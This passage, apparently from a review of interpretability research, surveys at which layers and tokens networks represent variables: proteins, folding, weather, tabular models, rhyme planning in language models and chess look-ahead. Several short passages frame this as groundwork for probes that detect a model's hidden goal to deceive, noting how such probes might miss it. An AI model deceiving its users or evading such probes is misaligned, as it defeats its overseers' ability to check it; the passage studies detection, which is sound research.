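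Predictions of local shape and of binding to small molecules, which concern single residues, improved steadily with depth in most models. Predictions about whole proteins instead improved rapidly in the first few layers, peaked, and then declined. The peak fell somewhere between 10% and 90% of depth, a range too wide to rule out many layers.

Joeres and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which rewards the models for predicting residues. To test this, they trained one model further on six tasks, most of them about whole proteins. Performance on the new task then generally improved from layer to layer through the last one, while the layers became worse at predicting residues. The best layer for reading a variable therefore depends partly on what training rewarded. Further training of a language model could likewise change which layer works best for a deception probe.

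Task difficulty had less effect on a probe's profile across layers. The profile for classifying proteins into ten cell locations had a correlation of 0.978 with the profile for classifying whether a protein is in a membrane. For two fluorescence tasks, the correlation was lower, at 0.681.

Other studies support a loose progression from chemistry to structure. *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025) examined ESM models of different sizes. Neurons for local chemistry, such as electric charge, were common in early layers, and the number of neurons for structure peaked slightly in the middle layers. Features related to a protein's function appeared relatively earlier in the 3-billion-parameter model than in the smaller ones.

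Contacts, which are pairs of residues that touch in the folded protein, are a harder test because the two residues may be far apart in the chain. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model trained to fold proteins. The researchers blanked one residue at a time and recorded how much the internal state of every other residue changed. The pattern of changes began to resemble the protein's true contacts by layer 11 and matched them best at layer 23, where 54% of the strongest long-range dependencies were real contacts, compared with 1.6% of residue pairs overall. Further training to predict function left the pattern intact through layer 23 and changed only the later layers. But blanking a residue changes the input, so this experiment does not show that the contact pattern at layer 23 affects the output.

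In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested how much each layer contributes to later ones in 26 models from seven families. They skipped one layer at some positions in the sequence and measured the change at others. In most families, skipping an early or middle layer had a large effect and skipping a late one had little. Csordás and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. In the largest ESM-2 model, with 15 billion parameters, a large fraction of the layers in the second half could be skipped, one at a time, with little effect on later layers.

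ESM3, which is also trained on protein structures, was the exception. Siji and colleagues used each layer's output to predict the effects of mutations and checked the predictions against laboratory measurements from 217 experiments. In the larger ProGen2 models, the predictions changed little after about the first half of the network. In ESM3, they barely improved until after the first 60% of layers. Siji and colleagues suggest that ESM3's early layers convert sequences and structures into a common format before the main computation begins. However, they applied the model's final prediction step to every layer, and this method has the same weakness on early layers as the logit lens.

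### How folding networks build a shape

Folding networks predict a protein's three-dimensional shape itself, which makes interventions easier to interpret. ESMFold passes the output of the language model ESM-2 through 48 blocks, each of which updates one vector for every residue and another for every pair of residues. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) examined how ESMFold and two other networks, OpenFold and Boltz-1, come to predict one of two simple shapes, a helix or a hairpin (two strands that run side by side in opposite directions).

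The researchers copied internal activity from a run on a protein with one shape into a run on a protein with the other, and checked whether the predicted shape changed. Copying both residue vectors and pair vectors in all 48 blocks succeeded in about 4,000 of 10,000 attempts. For those successful cases, they then copied only one kind of vector in a single block. Copying residue vectors worked best in early blocks, while copying pair vectors worked in later ones.

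Further experiments by Lu and colleagues show how information moves from residue vectors to pair vectors. After they copied residue vectors at block 0, the pair vectors changed to match within about ten blocks. Blocking the route from residue vectors to pair vectors over those blocks prevented the change. This is close to locating a computation, because it identifies where the information comes from, how it travels and when it moves.

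The depth still depends on the architecture. In Boltz-1, copying pair vectors worked from block 3 to block 47, almost the whole network. Boltz-1 transfers information from residues to pairs only in its first few blocks, so later residue vectors do not overwrite a copied pair vector. The range also depends on the size of the intervention. In ESMFold, copying only the pair vectors within the hairpin stopped working in the last blocks, but also copying those that link the hairpin to the rest of the protein extended the effect to block 47. Lu and colleagues think a narrow change made too late leaves too few blocks to fit the new shape into the rest of the protein.

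Lu and colleagues also tested particular variables, such as electric charge. Opposite charges attract, which can hold the two strands of a hairpin together. A linear decoder could distinguish positive from negative residues almost perfectly through most of the network, but changing the represented charge produced hairpins mainly when the change was made in early blocks. Charge therefore stays readable long after the network has used it, like the feature in the toy network's last layer.

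Distances between residues appeared later. Linear probes on the pair vectors predicted distance poorly at block 0 but explained about 90% of its variation in late blocks of all three networks. When Lu and colleagues reduced the represented distance between two strands, the networks predicted more hairpins, especially when the change was in middle to late blocks. For distance, unlike charge, the blocks where probes predicted best overlapped with the blocks where intervention worked.

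The three networks also share part of their internal representation. Lu and colleagues used a linear map to translate pair vectors from one network to another, then patched them in. Patching a single block of ESMFold succeeded in up to 22% of cases with vectors from ESMFold itself, 15% with vectors from OpenFold and 10% with vectors from Boltz-1. Vectors from all three networks worked in the same late blocks.

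In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked what information ESMFold's folding blocks add to ESM-2's. They trained one probe on activity from ESM-2's last layer and another on that activity plus sparse features from the folding blocks. The table gives some of the AUROC scores.

| Property | ESM-2 alone | With folding features |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two residues touch | 0.636 | 0.954 |
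| Whether paired strands run in the same direction | 0.873 | 0.959 |
| Whether a residue belongs to an active site | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Whether a residue is buried inside the protein | 0.827 | 0.827 |

The folding blocks greatly improved predictions about pairs of residues but added almost nothing to predictions about single residues, including whether a residue is buried. This casts doubt on Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the folding blocks compute burial, which they drew from an earlier test where a probe for burial improved with depth. Such improvement is weak evidence of new computation unless the later layers also provide more than earlier stages already did.

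### DNA and weather

Fewer studies have examined DNA models layer by layer, but their results also favour intermediate layers. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026) probed Nucleotide Transformer for splice sites, the places where a cell cuts and rejoins the RNA copied from DNA. Probes on intermediate layers predicted these sites better than probes on the final layer.

Researchers can decode a weather model's predictions of physical quantities, such as wind and pressure, at intermediate stages and compare them with the final forecast. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) did this for GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather by training a translator for each stage. Every block improved the forecast, but the quantities approached their final values at different rates.

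The study also checked a physical relationship called geostrophic balance, in which the force from pressure differences roughly cancels the effect of the Earth's rotation on moving air. Large weather systems satisfied it at every stage of processing, while smaller ones did so only in later layers. Some of the forecasting took place in the parts of the models that encode the input and decode the output, so a search confined to the middle of the network would miss it.

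In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in GraphCast associated with tropical cyclones. Modifying it changed developing hurricanes in the forecast in physically consistent ways, which is causal evidence for one variable. But *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) warns that editing a feature labelled as a physical process can improve a forecast even if the feature does not act as that process. Other features can affect the forecast without matching any quantity a meteorologist would recognise.

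### Redundant layers in tabular models

Tabular foundation models use table rows with known answers to predict the missing answers in other rows, such as whether a bank customer will leave. They do this without changing their weights. In *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger examined six of these models, including three versions of TabPFN, on 49 tasks that each had two possible answers.

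Balef and colleagues first followed the answer through the layers. Rows with the same answer gradually became more similar to each other than to rows with the other answer. The researchers then trained probes on one layer and tested them on others. Probes from early layers usually worked better on later layers than probes from later layers did on early ones, which suggests that later layers keep existing information and add more. In a third test, they trained a separate copy of the model's decoder for each layer. These decoders made good predictions from early layers, while the original decoder often needed many more layers, so the answer was readable well before it was in the format the original decoder requires.

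Next, Balef and colleagues changed the layers themselves:

- Skipping an early layer usually did the most damage, while skipping a middle or late one did little or none.
- Repeating a layer slightly improved some models, as it might if several layers perform the same kind of refinement.
- Swapping layers often did serious damage, especially in the second version of TabPFN. In language models, swapping neighbours was less harmful than deleting a layer.

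Balef and colleagues suggest either that some layers depend on a particular order, or that swapping layers is harder to recover from because it disturbs two of them. The second explanation cannot account for the contrast with language models, because a swap disturbs two layers there too.

A layer that can be skipped may still do useful work. Balef and colleagues skipped one layer and then read the prediction after each later layer. When they skipped a middle or late layer, the prediction often became worse immediately, but later layers then repaired it, which implies that their work overlaps with the skipped layer's. When they skipped the first layer, the prediction generally did not recover.

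If layers do overlapping work, one layer might do the work of several. To test this, Balef and colleagues trained three small models: one with six layers, one with a single layer, and one that ran a single layer six times. The single-layer model was clearly worse. The looped model performed almost as well as the six-layer model with 20% of the parameters (750,154 instead of 3,717,514). Because the looped model uses the same weights at all six steps, an investigator can't assign separate weights to early and late stages, but can still look for the step at which a variable appears. These models were small, however, and performed worse than the best full-sized ones.

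Balef and colleagues also compared their results with the four stages that Lad and colleagues proposed for language models.

| Language-model stage | Tabular counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Latent mapping, which puts the encoded table into a form that later layers can use | Less pronounced in two models that process the table more thoroughly beforehand |
| Feature engineering | Feature engineering and labelling | The model builds features and provisional answers together |
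| Prediction ensembling | Prediction ensembling, which adapts the answers to the model's decoder | Clear only in two versions of TabPFN |
| Residual sharpening | Prediction calibration | The last layer usually matters less than in a language model |

The last difference depends on the task. Skipping the last layer did matter in the TabPFN models when they had to predict a number instead of choosing a category. For those predictions, their decoder has to distinguish up to 5,000 ranges of values, which Balef and colleagues think requires more computation at the end of the network. The comparison supports a similar order of processing, but the stages overlap and one of them is hard to find in most of the models.

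### The domains compared

The table brings together the variables with the clearest evidence about layers. "Best readout" means the layers where a decoder worked best.

| Variable | Best readout | Does intervening there change the output? | Does the depth recur across models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object boundaries in images | Layers 5–6 of 12 | Not tested | One model tested |
| Distance in images | Layers 5–8 of 12 | Changes later probe readings; effect on classification not tested | One model tested |
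| Local shape of a protein | Deep layers | Not tested | Yes, in most protein language models tested |
| Properties of whole proteins | Between 10% and 90% of depth | Not tested | No |
| Charge in folding networks | Nearly all blocks | Yes, mainly in early blocks | Yes, in three networks |
| Distance in folding networks | Late blocks of 48 | Yes, in middle to late blocks | Yes, in three networks |
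| Splice sites in DNA | Intermediate layers | Not tested | One model tested |
| Missing answers in tables | Good from early layers with trained decoders | Skipping early layers usually does most damage | Broadly, with exceptions |

The most consistent results come from the folding networks, which perform the same task and have similar architectures. Even among these, Boltz-1 differs because it transfers information between its vectors at a different point. For several of the other variables, researchers have only a readout.

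### Checking a variable against measurement

In protein-folding networks, researchers can compare an internal variable, such as the distance between two residues, with a laboratory measurement. They can then distinguish a layer that represents the true distance from one that represents the network's own mistaken estimate. Without the measurement, a probe that matched the network's output would look successful in both cases.

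Liu and colleagues found that features from the last block of ESMFold explained 84% of the variation in the network's confidence in its predictions, but only 60% of the variation in the accuracy of those predictions, which had to be measured against reference structures. Someone who had only the network's confidence might have overestimated how well these features track accuracy.

Known physics also lets an investigator predict the result of an intervention, such as that two strands with the same charge should repel each other. When Lu and colleagues made ESMFold represent two strands as having the same charge in early blocks, the predicted strands moved about 10 ångströms apart, several times the length of a chemical bond. Representing helices as oppositely charged brought them closer. A change that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to move the structures in the expected direction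 both times.

No instrument can measure a model's goal in this way. Researchers usually infer the goal from the instructions they gave the model or from its behaviour, and either inference may be wrong. If a probe detects no goal to deceive, the model may have no such goal or the probe may have missed it. Researchers can test their method on a model they trained to have a particular goal, but a goal they did not intend might be represented differently.

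Measured variables are useful for testing a method before applying it to goals. If a technique cannot find distance in a folding network, its failure to find a hidden aim in a language model deserves little trust. Success with distance is weaker evidence about whether the technique can find goals, because training directly rewards folding networks for getting distances right and may never reward a clear representation of a goal. In the vacuum-cleaner salesperson example, an investigator could check a decoded battery life against the actual twenty minutes, but would have no such figure for checking a decoded intention to mislead the customer.

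## Where do language models plan ahead?

Language models can settle on a later word before writing the words that lead up to it, but neither the layer nor the token position where this happens is the same in every model. Researchers call this latent planning if the preparation stays inside the network and never appears in the text. Most of the evidence comes from rhyming poetry, where an investigator can check the goal, because a pronouncing dictionary shows whether a line achieved it. (Networks that play chess and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, also look ahead.)

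### The carrot couplet

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of producing such a line. A model can improvise, writing sensible words one at a time and finding a rhyme only at the end, or it can plan, picking "rabbit" first and writing towards it.

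The Anthropic researchers broke Claude's activity into sparse features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, the token that ends the first line, before the model had written any of the second. To find out whether these features mattered, the researchers used a suppress-and-inject test:

1. Choose a token position, such as the newline.
2. Suppress the features for "rabbit" there.
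3. Inject a feature for a different word, such as "green".
4. Let the model write the second line, and check both the last word and the words before it.
5. Repeat the test at other token positions.

For a single layer, the edit is

h′ = h − s × d(rabbit) + t × d(green)

Here h is the vector at the chosen token, each d is a feature's direction, and s and t set the strength of the edit.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features without injecting another word produced "His hunger was a powerful habit". This removed the phrase "like a starving" as well as the final word, so the features had shaped the middle of the line as well as its end. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" changed Claude's whole next line from its usual "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.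 The edit had an effect only when applied at the newline.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or the features may not capture all of its plans. Claude's weights are private, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment, and later studies therefore used models with public weights.

### Forward and backward planning

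*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning. Forward planning requires an internal representation that causes a particular word to appear at least two tokens later. Backward planning requires the same representation to shape the words in between so that they lead up to the planned word.

Suppose a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin probably did nothing to produce "is", and the second condition fails. Claude's couplet meets both conditions.

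In a couplet, the result also depends on which token's representation the experimenter changes. If the first line ends in "fright", changing the model's representation of that word will change the rhyme, much as editing the prompt would. This shows that the model retains the sound it has to rhyme with, which a model that improvises must also do. Getting the same effect by changing the representation at the newline is better evidence of preparation, because a newline has no sound, so the model must have copied the rhyme requirement there.

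### Readable at the newline but rarely used there

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what probes can read at the newline with what the model uses there. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word the model would write, then tested them on 200 more.

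In the largest model of each family, probes at the newline predicted the rhyme much better than probes at the first word of the second line. This difference grew with model size, rising in Gemma-3 from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the smaller Qwen and Llama models, it was not clearly above zero. The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the newline on average. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency, so the models seem to gather information about the rhyme at the newline because the task requires it.

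Patching gave a very different result. Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts, such as a first line ending in "fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied activity from one run into the other, at either the last word or the newline, and had the model write the second line 20 times for each pair. The table shows how often the second line used the other prompt's rhyme when they patched every layer at one position.

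| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the newline between the two lines to produce the rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the newline, but replacing all the activations there had almost no effect on the rhyme. These two models drew directly on the rhyme word in the first line while writing the second.

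It is unknown why Gemma-3-27B is an exception. Gemma's tokenizer gives the newline its own token, while Qwen's and Llama's merge it with the preceding comma. But Gemma-3-12B uses the newline no more than the other models do, so the tokenizer alone cannot explain the difference.

### How control moves to the newline

Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers. In early layers, patching the last word redirected the rhyme and patching the newline did not. Around layer 30, the newline's effect overtook the last word's, a crossover Ma and Rui call a handoff. Patching the newline worked best at layer 33, just past the middle of the network, where it redirected 63% of the lines (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%).

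In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, by contrast, patching the last word worked well at every layer. Like the toy network's flat curve, this result does not show at which layer information about the rhyme moves from that word to later tokens.

Ma and Rui looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the newline. They first replaced the output of one head at a time at the newline, in layers 27 to 45, and no single head had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the newline to the last word. The top three directed at least 95% of their attention to that word, but replacing their outputs together had almost no effect. Replacing the outputs of the top five redirected 46% of the lines.

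A stricter test isolated the route from the last word through these heads to the newline. The experimenters ran the original prompt with only the last word's vector replaced and recorded what each head wrote at the newline. They then inserted only those recordings into a fresh run of the original prompt. Doing this with five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, redirected 57% of the lines, which was 90% of the effect of replacing the whole vector at the best layer. Neither random sets of heads nor feed-forward blocks had any effect.

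The attention heads are probably redundant. If one head carries the new rhyme while the others still carry the old one, the model uses the old one. A search for the components behind a lie could miss a group like this if it tested each component separately.

The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only five pairs of prompts, and the rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. The crossover is more certain because a larger test again found it near layer 30 in Gemma-3-27B. That test, which used average differences between ten rhyme sounds for steering, found no effect at the newline in the other two large models.

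### Sparse features in two small models

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's finding in two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. He uses "prolepsis" to mean an early decision that attention heads sustain and no later layer corrects.

One of his prompts is a four-line poem whose third line ends in "about" and whose last line stops after "And found a hidden passage". He suppressed the features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected a feature for "around", one token position at a time. The probability of "around" stayed near 5 in 100 million at every position except the last token of the prompt, where it rose to 46%.

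The first version of the paper presented this spike as a replication of Claude's planning site. A correction in July 2026 withdrew that claim because further experiments had shown that the same intervention has no effect at the newline in these models. The finding that the edit works at a single position does replicate, and Jacopin now calls this position a "commitment site".

Even that may be too strong, because the token after the commitment site is the rhyming word itself. Jacopin chose features whose directions resemble the vectors of particular words, so injecting the one for "around" there raises the score of "around" almost directly. A model that never planned would show the same spike. Large effects were also uncommon. In Gemma, with the smaller set of features, the injected word reached 10% probability in only 9 of 136 combinations of prompt and rhyme.

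Before this, Jacopin had tried six standard methods on Gemma, including steering with average differences and patching from another prompt. None made the target word the model's top prediction, though patching greatly weakened the original prediction. He concludes that among the methods he tried, only steering with sparse features can detect planning.

That comparison is uneven. According to the paper's appendix, four of the six failed methods also injected sparse features, but chose them differently. None of the six suppressed the old rhyme first. Jacopin also counted those methods as successful only if the target ranked first, whereas he scored the final method by the target's probability. The final method's success may be due as much to suppression, better-chosen features and a more sensitive score as to sparse features in general.

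Jacopin also tested whether planning and factual recall use the same attention heads. In Llama 3.2 1B, he looked for heads whose attention changed when he altered either a rhyme or the subject of a factual question. Five heads recurred across the rhyming prompts, at an average of 46% of the model's depth. The heads that recurred for facts were deeper in the model, at 80%, and none of the five rhyming heads was among the ten that responded most to facts.

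This supports separate routes, but not a general depth for planning. In Gemma 2 2B, the ten heads that responded most to a rhyme intervention were all in layers 17 to 24 of 26, much deeper than the 46% depth in Llama. The evidence for separate routes is also limited, because there were only four rhyming prompts, compared with 89 pairs of factual prompts, and for one rhyme the head that responded most was also the leading head for facts. A change in attention also doesn't prove that a head carried the decision.

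### Steering 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To turn an "-ing" rhyme into an "-ight" rhyme, they computed a steering vector:

v = 1.5 × (average activity for "-ight" lines − average activity for "-ing" lines)

Given "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma-2-9B normally continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Adding the steering vector v to the residual stream at one layer and one token changed the continuation to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

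Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, usually in lower layers. Steering at the newline worked clearly in only two, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui had singled out Gemma-3-27B but did not test Gemma-2-9B. A sparse feature in Gemma-2-9B fits this pattern. It responds to words that rhyme with "night" and to the newline after a line ending in one, but not to the newline at the end of the couplet, when the rhyme is already complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B does not respond to the newline.

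Even Gemma-3-27B still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the newline, or to the last word instead. It stopped only when they blocked both. So although patching showed that activity at the newline can redirect the rhyme, the model can rhyme without it.

In Gemma-2-9B, two heads in layers 30 and 31 accounted for much of the plan's effect on the output. Copying only their activity from a steered run recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they influenced the next word only at certain points, usually late in the line. The feed-forward blocks in layers 30 to 39 then turned the heads' signal into particular words. The model therefore stores a plan and acts on it in different layers and at different tokens.

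The open models also seem to prepare a sound more reliably than a particular word such as Claude's "rabbit". When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "light" and "night", which rhyme, the probability of the target word moved by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B.

### Planning against improvisation

Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the same carrot couplet that Claude had been given. Gemma completed the rhyme with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but this line alone doesn't show whether it had planned "habit" in advance or chose it only at the end of the line.

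A feature counted as evidence of planning only if it passed a two-part test. First, it had to point towards a later word, as judged by applying the logit lens to its direction. Second, suppressing it at an earlier token had to change the next word, change at least one other word on the way to the later word, and remove the later word from the text. No feature passed both parts. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the final step, where they combined with cues for the right sound and for the idea of compulsion in "had to grab", which is improvisation by the study's definition.

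The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. In one task it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Just before the model wrote a comma to introduce the sorting rule, it had an active feature for the "1" that would appear eight tokens later. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests. On other coding tasks the model improvised, and it could switch between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

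The features for planned code appeared at very different depths. In the sorting task, the earliest was in layer 0, the first layer. In a task about rearranging digits, the earliest feature for the planned word "sort" was in layer 17. The layer 0 result is less certain because the logit lens is unreliable there. Suppressing that feature might also change how the model understands the task, which would lead it to write a different program without the expected token.

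Hanna and Ameisen found that larger models are better at planning over very short distances. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model must anticipate the answer "accountant" to choose "an" before it. Models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time.

Ablating features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. Strengthening them fivefold in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Freezing all the other features made the effect much weaker, so the "accountant" features work largely through others that promote "a" or "an". The planned word therefore influences the word before it through a chain of features that researchers can identify.

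Couplets gave a weaker result. In the larger Qwen3 models, features for the end of a line became active near the end of the second line. They directed attention back to the end of the first line, so the model retrieved the rhyme sound shortly before using it. This agrees well with the patching results for Qwen3, where the newline had no effect and the last word of the first line continued to have one.

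### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which token each experiment changed. Maar and colleagues describe planning as universal from 1 billion parameters upwards, based on changing the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui find a planning site in one model out of 14, based on changing the newline. Both teams found that changing the last word was effective in nearly every model, and that changing the newline was effective in Gemma-3-27B.

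The dispute about Gemma 2 2B is over what counts as planning. Jacopin describes early commitment and Nainani and colleagues describe improvisation, but in both studies the features for the rhyming word had an effect only at the token just before that word. If planning must affect the words leading up to the rhyme, both results count as improvisation.

The disagreement about backward planning is harder to settle. Maar and colleagues gave a model second lines it had written, without the first line or the last word, and asked it to fill in the ending. For example, they tested whether a model given "And stood for years, enduring every" would still choose "trick" or a word that rhymes with it. All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so their second lines had been leading up to it. Lines written while a model was being steered toward a new rhyme led up to that rhyme about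 as well.

Hanna and Ameisen instead kept the first line and steered the model towards a new rhyme. They then compared two versions of the unfinished second line, one written with steering and one without. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after either version, so the words written under steering did not lead to it any better. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3 models do little backward planning in couplets.

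The two tests differ in sensitivity. With the steering still on, the model has a strong cue for the rhyme, which may hide a small contribution from the words just before the rhyme. Maar's test removes that cue, but some of the effect it attributes to planning may come from topic, since lines ending in "-ight" are often about night or light. A steering vector averaged over many such lines will carry some of that meaning as well as the sound, so it would tend to produce words that suit "light" even if the model planned nothing. A cleaner test would use steering vectors from lines with the same rhyme and unrelated subjects.

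One of Maar's smaller experiments avoids this problem. Maar and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B a prompt saying that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and had it continue from "Now there". It normally wrote "are 3". Steering at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of attempts and "1" in 58%. To check whether steering had changed only the verb, and the number had followed from it, they wrote "is" into the prompt themselves. The model never answered "1", so the steering vector must have carried some information about the number itself. The figures come from one favourable prompt, and steering worked much less well on others, but this is some of the clearest evidence of planning in an open model.

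### How far ahead a model prepares

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured the distance over which early computation is informative about later output. They compressed a model's activity on the prompt into one of a limited number of codes, and did the same for its final-layer state at each later token. They then calculated the mutual information between the two codes, A and B:

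I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

The sum runs over every pair of values. If each code had two equally common values and the codes always matched, the mutual information would be 1 bit. If the codes were unrelated, it would be 0.

The distance depended on the task. In small transformers trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In models trained to find a path through a network of numbered points, it stayed high along the path. On short paths, the models' activity on the prompt contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the destination.

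The path-finding models also represented routes they did not take. Each puzzle had two correct paths and one decoy. On short paths, the model's activity on the prompt shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was 1.45, and the model found a correct path 60% of the time. An investigator who decodes a possible future output from a model may therefore have found one that the model will not produce, like the "habit" feature that was active while Claude wrote about a rabbit.

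These measurements are correlations, and the prompt contains the whole puzzle. The comparison of paths controls for this with a decoy, but the measurement of distance does not. The method also pools activity from every layer except the last, so it estimates how far ahead a model prepares but not in which layers.

### Depth and token position

The table shows where interventions have redirected a later word in the open models.

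| Model | What changed | Effective token | Effective layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Rhyme | Last word of the line, then the newline | Last word up to about layer 30 of 62; newline from about 30 to 40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Rhyme | Last word or newline | Lower layers for the last word, middle layers for the newline |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Rhyme | Last word | All layers tested |
| Gemma-2-2B | Later code | A word in the task or in the code so far | Earliest features in layers 0 and 17 of 26 |
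| Most of Maar's 23 models | Answer to a question | Usually the last word of the question, sometimes the question mark | Middle layers |

Planning has no typical depth. It repeatedly appears in the middle layers when a model copies a requirement to a boundary such as the newline, which makes sense because some layers must first work out the requirement and later ones must act on it. But Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B are the only open models known to do this with rhymes. In the others, the information stays at the rhyme word, and patching or steering there does not identify a particular layer.

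Token position is easier to predict, though it also varies. The effective token is usually the one that sets the requirement, a boundary just after it, or the last token before the output. Which of these matters can differ within a model family, as it does between Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B. An investigator would do best to both probe and intervene at all three positions, across all layers.

Planning is unusually easy to search for in poetry, because the investigator knows that the line must rhyme and where it will end. The vacuum-cleaner salesperson's lie has no such known point to examine, although written reasoning might provide one if the model commits to the deception in an identifiable sentence.

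## Where do game-playing networks look ahead?

Some game-playing networks represent moves several turns ahead and use them to choose their next move. In a chess network with 15 separate layers, this look-ahead has a large effect about three-quarters of the way through. In networks that play Sokoban by running the same few layers over and over, the plan develops across the repetitions, and every layer holds a version of it.

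Games allow stricter tests of planning than poems do. Many words can complete a rhyme, but a chess puzzle can have a single winning line, and a solver program can find the shortest solution to a Sokoban level. Before looking inside the network, researchers therefore know which future moves a good plan should contain.

Early research on chess networks looked for concepts rather than plans. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed it for a broad range of human chess concepts and mapped when they appeared in training and where in the network. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts that human players lack, and four leading grandmasters studied positions illustrating them. Neither project tested whether the network considers future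 moves.

### A future move in Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) ran that test on Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela normally uses a search program to try out moves, but the researchers studied its policy network alone. This network is a transformer that takes one position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass. It has 15 layers, numbered from 0, and treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Attention can carry information between any two squares in either direction.

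Each puzzle had one winning line of at least three moves, counting both players' moves. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The researchers kept about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because these were less likely to be solvable by simple pattern recognition.

For patching, they altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activity from the altered position into the original run, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the fall in the log odds of the winning move:

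log odds = log [p / (1 − p)]

Here p is the move's probability. In early layers, the altered square mattered most. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%. In the last layers, the first move's landing square (g6) mattered most, as expected, because the network scores a move from the vectors at its starting and landing squares.

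Important information thus moves from h4 to g6 late in the network, and one attention head carries part of it. Head 12 in layer 12 often attends from the first move's landing square to the third move's. Setting that one attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, removing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so the network probably moves the information in other ways too.

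Other heads seem to work out what a future move would lead to. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads, out of 360, whose attention follows the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the rook's landing square, except back to its starting square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continued past the third move. These heads are spread fairly evenly over all 15 layers, so the strong patching effect at layer 10 does not mean the whole look-ahead happens there.

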